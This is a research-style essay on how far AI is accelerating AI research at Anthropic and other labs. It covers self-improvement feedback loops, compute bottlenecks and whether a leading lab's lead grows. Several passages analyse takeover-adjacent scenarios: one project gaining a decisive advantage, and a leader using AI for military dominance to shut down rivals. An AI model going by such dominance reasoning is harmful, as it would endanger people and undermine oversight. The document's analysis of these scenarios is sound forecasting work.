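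Amdahl's law can also understate the gain, because people change how they work. When experiments become easy to set up, a researcher may try ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one.

The hard part is estimating *p*. Epoch AI has made a start by listing more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. But the list can't be used in the formula without the number of hours each task takes. Labs could help by publishing how their researchers divide their time and how their research budgets are split between staff and computing, which would both be harder to misread than lines of code.

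Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work by people and AI, and compute means the chips that run experiments. If labour becomes 2.7 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes only 1.7 times as fast. The fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey would make it 2.1 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, but any formula in which experiments matter will shrink the gain in a similar way.

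### Measuring the whole lab

A direct approach is to check whether the pace of improvement in a lab's models has changed. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's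 earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

These figures cover tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the same speed-up may not apply to more complex work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli objects that experimental compute matters too. A lab whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. This is because, under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast.

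By METR's figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.6. If AI's share is only half, which is Tadepalli's upper limit, the speedup from AI is about 1.3. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 and AI caused half of it, the speedup from AI falls to about 1.2. These estimates all slightly understate AI's total effect, because Anthropic's staff were already using some AI before October 2025.

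Anthropic's estimate is similar. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less confidence, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR separately judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's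 early-warning threshold by mid-July. Crossing a company's threshold would not by itself show that the speed-up is large enough to keep progress accelerating.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If that is right, Anthropic is faster partly because of knowledge that its rivals could also use.

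No one has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese lab, so the difference in speed-up between a leader and a follower is unknown. It is probably smaller than the speed-up itself, because a rival that pays for access to Claude gets some of the same help. The leader's advantage comes from its unreleased models and from what its staff have learned about using them.

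## Testing whether the speed-up feeds on itself

In autumn 2026, AI was probably making Anthropic's models improve about 1.5 times as fast as they would have without it. The pace may not keep rising, because ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already taken some of the easiest gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required a growing research effort. AI progress can keep speeding up on its own only if better models add research effort faster than the research gets harder.

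*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

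If the number of papers needed rises by only half with each doubling, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take two months, one and a half months and a little over one month. Progress then speeds up without any new chips.

The speed-up depends on how much more work each doubling of software takes than the last, and progress slows if the work more than doubles. Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Even a slowing loop can produce large gains for a while. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year.

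### Three links in a loop

Eth and Davidson start from AI that can already do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also covers partial automation, so it can be compared with current data. Their loop has three links:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable.
2. More capable models add to research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with the chips that run experiments.
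3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. Progress accelerates by itself if

response of capability to algorithms × response of research effort to capability × return to research > 1.

The return to research measures the third link and already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the product is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. If it is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

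Cunningham and colleagues had rough estimates for two of the three factors. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, so algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Labs have also roughly tripled their staff and experimental chips each year. The return is therefore about ln(3)/ln(3), or 1, which means that algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

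Cunningham and colleagues use ECI scores to estimate how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Doubling training compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They define capability as *e* raised to the ECI score, so the elasticity is 6.5.

Each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would alone have to raise Anthropic's research effort by that much.

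The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they estimated in the company's survey, the gain per point is ln(4)/16, or about 9%. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

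Even 9% is probably too high. The survey probably overstates the gain in staff productivity, and using Greenblatt's formula to account for experimental compute lowers the figure to about 5%. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Mythos Preview, with the score of another, Opus 4.8.

On these numbers, AI progress was not accelerating by itself, but the loop still amplified other improvements. At 9% per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. A 1% improvement from hiring more people would lead to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A lab in this position gets more from each new researcher or chip but has to keep adding them to maintain its pace.

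### How firm the numbers are

A different estimate of algorithmic progress could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. The table shows how the requirement changes if research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Response of research effort needed |
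|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 |

Only the tenfold estimate brings the requirement below the observed 0.09. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

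How much research effort rises with capability is the least certain factor, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on it. They suggest that lab budgets could be used to check it. If labs spend sensibly, the share of the research budget that goes on running AI indicates how much a little more AI labour would add. Existing estimates imply that a model one ECI point better is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. For that one-point gain to raise total research effort by 15%, AI labour would have to take up at least half of the research budget. No lab publishes this share, but labs probably still spend much less on AI labour than on staff and experiments.

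The response is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably contributed more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those eight would be 17%, above the threshold. That is an extreme case, but the newest models could meet the condition well before the average does.

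In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds the question more evenly balanced. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research each chip yields on those tasks, and shows that both have to grow fast enough for the speed-up to feed on itself. If each chip yields more research but AI takes on few new tasks, the remaining human work slows the rest. If AI takes on new tasks but each chip yields no more research, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work.

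To estimate how fast AI takes on new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1, but the return for efficiency is only 1.07. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them.

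Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The result depends mostly on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in his sources range from 9% to more than threefold. His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, which probably makes it too optimistic, but it makes little allowance for AI that becomes better than any human at choosing what to study.

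### When chips and easy ideas run out

Researchers disagree about whether extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how the mix of staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They modelled the same data in two ways and got opposite answers.

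If total research compute is what matters, labour and chips appear to replace each other easily. As computing became much cheaper relative to labour, labs bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and any value above 1 means that abundant labour can make up for scarce chips.

If progress instead depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading models, the estimate is about zero. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. In that case, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, progress could accelerate only if it would also have accelerated with human researchers alone, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

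The data are too weak to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, one per lab per year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a lab can run, which the pessimistic result depends on. The ratio also looks much too low. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

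Ho and Whitfill (2025) make a related calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They suppose that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what research inputs contribute, so AI labour would strengthen only the remaining third. This assumption cuts the estimated returns roughly threefold, to below 1, which supports the pessimists.

A lab without more chips may also be unable to use the best new methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested saved a modest amount of computing that did not depend on the scale of training.

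The change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models, was different because its benefit grew with performance. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023's leading models, even an early transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM. Together, this change and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

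If future breakthroughs resemble the transformer, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would gain little from them and might not recognise them in small tests. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* therefore treats the step from small models to large ones as a central point in the debate. The lab with the most chips would also gain more from a new method than a smaller rival that knew it too.

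However, the largest models in the study by Gundlach and colleagues had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over an enormous range. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, before models that reason at length. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern, which is that labs had little reason to look for methods that work well at small scale while the supply of chips was growing. A lab that could not get more chips might look for such methods and find them.

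AI may also use up the easy ideas faster than people do. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their first speed-ups cost little, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human researchers cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, but spending on them kept producing speed-ups for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

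A shortage of data could also weaken the loop. Training time is less likely to stop it. Eth and Davidson accept that training each new model takes months, but they expect labs to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

### Spurts and narrow gains

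Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and even eliminating it would cut the total by only 50%. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

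A spurt is hard to tell from a lasting acceleration while it is happening. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and finds that fast progress is not evidence that a lab has crossed it. A lab with many researchers and chips can improve its models quickly even if its self-improvement loop is weak, and a lab that has only just crossed the threshold may appear to make ordinary progress for some time. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

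Burtsev also shows that a group of labs can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. This can happen if one lab's discoveries improve the tools of another, whose discoveries then help the first. AI progress as a whole would then speed itself up, but no single company would control the feedback loop.

The acceleration could be narrow as well as brief. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may soon improve very quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and making training code run faster, but more slowly at most other work. That would be enough to keep the loop going, because it needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. A leader could then be far ahead in AI research but gain little from it in the wider economy. The acceleration might broaden, though, if the AI discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

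### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates of *r* by Epoch AI, which compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort in several fields. Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 extends to both sides of the threshold.

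These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson raised *r* to between 1 and 4 to account for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while the stock of chips was growing. They put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at 30% to 60% if AI could do all AI research, the stock of chips stayed fixed and people did not step in to prevent it. The upward adjustments are largely guesswork, and each could double the estimate, so the range for *r* deserves less weight than the figures for individual fields.

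They also have an answer to the shortage of experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. A huge AI workforce could also choose its experiments more carefully, find bugs before each run and stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear.

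The case that the speed-up feeds on itself is stronger if the supply of chips can grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and a richer economy pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to unlimited growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain the acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

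This is consistent with the 9% figure, which applies to a period when AI did only part of the research. Once AI can do all of it, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so gains in capability increase research effort much more than before.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether those researchers could keep making progress without a matching increase in large experiments. If well-designed small experiments can replace most large ones, a return to research only slightly above 1 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If they can't, the pace of research would jump with full automation, but progress would then depend on the supply of chips again.

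Labs could test directly whether the speed-up feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing how much progress they make. Replacing some of the staff with AI agents would make the experiment cheaper.

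## Working out whether the gap widens or closes

If two AI labs follow exactly the same path six months apart, faster progress widens the gap in capability but leaves the gap in time at six months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the leader is always about 1.7 times ahead (the square root of 3). If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the leader is 3.2 times ahead, and if it rises a hundredfold, 10 times.

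At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of efficiency, these leads equal about 3.6, 7.5 and 15 points. The last is nearly the difference in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Equal labs with different feedback

The proportional gap can change over time, depending on how strongly better AI feeds back into research. Cunningham and colleagues also express their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration as a total elasticity of 1. Total elasticity is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in efficiency rises when efficiency is 1% higher.

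In the simplest case, efficiency *A* changes according to

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^ε

where *k* stands for the lab's staff, chips and other inputs, and ε is the total elasticity. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* × *A*^(ε − 1). Suppose both labs have the same fixed inputs. If ε is below 1, the lab with the higher *A* grows more slowly in percentage terms, so the proportional gap shrinks. If ε is exactly 1, both labs grow at the same rate and the gap holds. If ε is above 1, the leader grows faster and the gap widens.

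The table shows how many times ahead the leader is in each case, starting from a six-month lead, or a factor of 1.73.

| Total elasticity | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1.2 | 1.73 | 2.02 | 2.67 | 5.06 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell because it reaches each level with the same inputs the leader had. The growth in the bottom row can't continue for long. At an elasticity of 1.2, the leader's efficiency would become infinite after about 4.3 years, and a real lab would run short of chips, data or ideas well before then. If the current feedback is below the threshold, as the calculation with the 9% figure suggested, the top row is the better guide to what would happen if inputs stopped growing.

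In practice inputs are growing quickly, and this can help the follower. If both labs have the same number of chips on any given date, the follower works on each problem with more chips than the leader had when it solved that problem. Gan (2026) gives an example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper about pausing AI development. Research capacity doubles every year, and the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader. It would reach the leader's present level in 4.4 months. If it started the same research a year later, it would need about 2.4 months. A follower whose chips also arrive six months late stays six months behind.

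The lead in time lengthens only if the follower is also worse off in some other way, such as having fewer chips, less money or poorer data than the leader had at the same stage. If the leader's efficiency triples each year while the follower's rises only 2.5-fold, a six-month lag grows to ten months in two years. Self-improving AI can contribute to this if the leader uses its better models to win customers and spends the income on chips the follower can't afford, but that is a different mechanism from AI speeding up AI research.

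### Does a small lead become insurmountable?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI can do most AI research, any gap in capability "could only grow over time", so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The paper attributes this view to others and cites Amodei's sentence about a durable advantage as one example.

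The first half of the claim is true only under certain conditions. Automating AI research doesn't guarantee a total elasticity above 1, and even above 1 the gap can shrink if the follower copies fast enough. The second half doesn't follow from the first. In the bottom row of the table, the gap grows without limit, yet the follower always reaches the leader's current level within six months. If progress then levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau six months after the leader.

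The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop the follower. Under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues explain, the leader would do this by turning its AI into a military advantage and then shutting down rival programmes by threat or force. Whether that would work depends on weapons, deterrence and political will, which equations for AI research don't model.

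Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, makes a more careful version of the argument. He thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from far better systems. If efficiency rose ten-thousandfold in a year, for example, a six-month lead would mean a 100-fold advantage in efficiency. But the argument holds only if progress is that steep and the leader recognises its advantage and acts on it before the follower catches up.

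### Adding copying

So far the follower has had to discover everything for itself. In Gan's model it also copies, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The follower's speed is therefore

own research + δ × gap

where δ is the rate of copying. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v* and the follower's own research at a speed *a*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ. At that point the leader's extra speed and the follower's copying cancel out.

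The formula shows why a general speed-up in AI research might do little for the leader. Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, roughly the recent pace of the frontier, and the follower would gain 7 without copying. Suppose δ is 1 a year, which would close 63% of the gap in a year if the leader stood still. I have no measurements for the follower's 7 points or for δ; I chose them because they produce a realistic lag of six months.

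| What AI speeds up | Gap in ECI points | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 6 months |
| The leader's research doubles in speed | 21 | 9 months |
| Both labs' research doubles in speed | 14 | 6 months |
| Both labs' research and the copying double in speed | 7 | 3 months |

However fast the leader moves, its lead in time also settles below 1/δ (one year in this example), provided that copying still closes the same share of the gap. Even a follower that discovered nothing itself would trail by only a year, so a leader that wants a longer lead has to slow the copying.

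The follower's dependence on copying matters most if the leader stops. In Gan's analysis, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, because less remains to copy as it gets closer. The follower's own research is so slow that the leader could cut the share of its chips doing research from 50% to about 0.9% without ever losing first place. A follower that is also six months behind, but has equal computing power and copies nothing, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months.

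These figures come from a scenario. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 81% is the value at which the model reproduces those two figures, so it isn't evidence of how much any real lab copies.

Public rankings of language models provide some evidence of catching up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. After accounting for how good the developer's previous model was, a stronger rival doesn't predict a better new model. Copying would be expected to produce such a link, so the catch-up may come more from easy gains in neglected areas. A model that scored badly by chance would also tend to have a successor that scores higher, and the study can't separate these explanations.

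### RAND's model of two economies

Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND puts self-reinforcement and catch-up into one equation. It compares two economies, and measures the technology gap Δ*x* as the natural logarithm of the leader's technology level divided by the follower's. The gap changes according to

d(Δ*x*)/d*t* = φ + λ × Δ*x* + β × Δ*z*

The first term, φ, is a temporary head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. In the last term, Δ*z* is the leader's advantage in using AI across its economy, and β is how much that experience improves its technology. The middle term matters most here. If λ is negative, copying and the follower's own efforts outweigh any self-reinforcement, and the gap tends to close. The gap reinforces itself and grows if λ is positive.

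With the other terms at zero, the gap halves in about five years if λ is −0.14 and doubles in about 1.4 years if λ is +0.5. The gap is a logarithm, so doubling it squares the ratio. At a λ of +0.5, a leader whose technology starts out twice as good would have technology four times as good after 1.4 years and sixteen times as good after 2.8.

The two-lab example helps to show what a positive λ requires. For labs with equal inputs and a small gap,

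λ ≈ (ε − 1) × growth rate − catch-up rate

If efficiency triples every year, its growth rate is ln(3), or about 1.1. RAND's central estimate of the catch-up rate, based on how quickly research loses its value, is about 15% a year. The gap would then widen only if ε were above 1.14. The follower in Gan's model copies much faster, closing 10.6% of the gap each month, so ε would have to exceed about 2.2. This comparison is rough because the two models measure technology on different scales. Still, self-sustaining acceleration clearly doesn't widen the gap between otherwise equal labs unless it is strong enough to outpace copying.

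The gap in RAND's model can also widen through the deployment flywheel or the reinvestment loop, even if the technology does not reinforce itself. Two further equations track the gaps in deployment and hardware, which affect income and feed back into technology.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with four lengths of head start and two speeds at which investment responds to income. Each run used random values from wide ranges for most of the other parameters and simulated the two economies over 20 years. The model treats advanced AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so its results apply to a world with AI much more capable than today's.

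About 21% of the runs converged. In 2,024 runs, or just over half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's, which takes a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year for two decades. Of these runs, 1,942 had a positive λ. The remaining runs diverged so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's.

A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common. When investment responded quickly, its share rose from 45.8% with a three-month head start to 62.0% with a two-year one. The share that converged barely changed. In linear equations like these, the coefficients, not the size of the initial lead, determine whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks.

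RAND concludes in its summary that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The simulations don't establish this, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from the range −0.30 to +0.50. That choice of range should make λ positive, and technology self-reinforcing, in 62.5% of runs, or about 2,500 of the 4,000. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so.

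Those two percentages are more useful than the overall result. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks λ has a 20% chance of being positive should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, not 50%.

The top of the range for λ is also doubtful. RAND starts from software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. RAND assumes that half of the extra growth matters for technology in general and that a quarter of that half survives copying, leaving 0.53. This is the amount by which the gap grows each year, but the equation multiplies it by the gap. The two methods agree only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. For larger leads, the equation makes the gap grow much faster than the calculation supports.

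The linear equations make this worse because nothing in the technology equation slows the divergence. With λ at 0.5, a leader that starts 10% ahead in technology is about three times ahead after five years and more than a million times ahead after ten. RAND acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. The length of a growth spurt would also matter. If λ were 0.5 for two years and then fell to −0.14, the same 10% lead would rise to about 30% and shrink back to 14% over the next five years.

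### Acting after the gap has opened

RAND also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting only once the leader's income was five times its own. One set of policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into more hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader can sell its AI in other countries.

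| Strong version of the policy | Hundredfold gaps prevented with self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gaps prevented without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without self-reinforcement, but by only 1.3 years with it.

The contrast partly reflects how Sytsma set up the test. Strong denial lowers λ by 0.06, while the positive draws of λ range up to 0.50, so the cut brings only 12% of them below zero. A policy that slowed the leader's research more, or that sped up copying, might do much better. The high success rate without self-reinforcement comes from only about 80 runs.

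RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This has some support where technology is self-reinforcing, since strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps when it began early. Without self-reinforcement, force mattered a great deal. Starting from the same fivefold gap, weak denial prevented 30.1% of the extreme outcomes and strong denial prevented 92.8%.

### One project or the whole field

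All these models start with a separate leader and follower. In an older debate, from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether AI would take off inside one project or across the whole field. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements, which projects would buy, copy and build on.

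*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* contrasts Yudkowsky's scenario with Hanson's. In Yudkowsky's, AI changes the world little before it crosses a critical threshold, and then one project suddenly has far more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined. In Hanson's, AI brings big changes before it reaches that threshold. Events have favoured Hanson on that point, because more than a billion people were using AI before any lab had fully automated its research. It is still unclear whether later progress will stay inside one lab.

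Paul Christiano raised a possibility between these positions in Katja Grace's reading group. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely, and it would have to take almost everyone else by surprise.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progressed smoothly. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered the world. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a company could extend one by using everyone's public research while keeping its own secret.

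Christiano objected that an AI project can't stay ahead without trading. It needs chips, energy and other companies' technology, so projects that traded would outgrow one that didn't. In a fast-growing economy, a company funded only by investors would also soon be poor compared with rivals that were selling their AI.

Kokotajlo later withdrew his argument because he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and the field produces 200 a year, so the company is six months ahead. If the field speeds up to 2,000 ideas a year and nearly all of them are public, the same 100 ideas put the company only 18 days ahead. It would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay six months ahead. If a leader produces only a small part of the field's progress, its lead in time therefore shrinks as the field accelerates, even if it never leaks anything.

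He still thought a single company could gain a decisive lead if it did around 30% of the important research when the acceleration began. Leading labs now keep their strongest models for internal use, which makes more of their progress private, but they also sell access to models that help their rivals do research. The more of this help they sell, the closer AI comes to Hanson's picture.

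## Judging whether capital and computing power protect incumbents

A leader whose discoveries leak can still stay ahead by outspending its rivals. AI companies have always been able to buy more experiments, but they also needed researchers to design them, who are scarce and expensive. Once AI does the research, the same chips can run both the experiments and the AI that designs them, so a company can buy more research without hiring more people.

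As a rough estimate, Greenblatt's formula for software progress implies that a leader with four times a follower's chips and equally productive staff makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. If chips also supplied all the labour, the leader would make progress four times as fast.

Labs are still far from that point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took up about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July. The share may be rising fast across the industry. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

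### What the leading labs spend

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times what it spent in all of 2023. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares this growth with threefold yearly growth at OpenAI. OpenAI started from a higher base and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

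Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading lab was using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
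| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These numbers don't predict very well how models rank. Anthropic probably had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026. SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google.

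OpenAI spends only about a tenth of its R&D compute on final training runs, and the share is also low at two much smaller Chinese companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million R&D compute total on these runs, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

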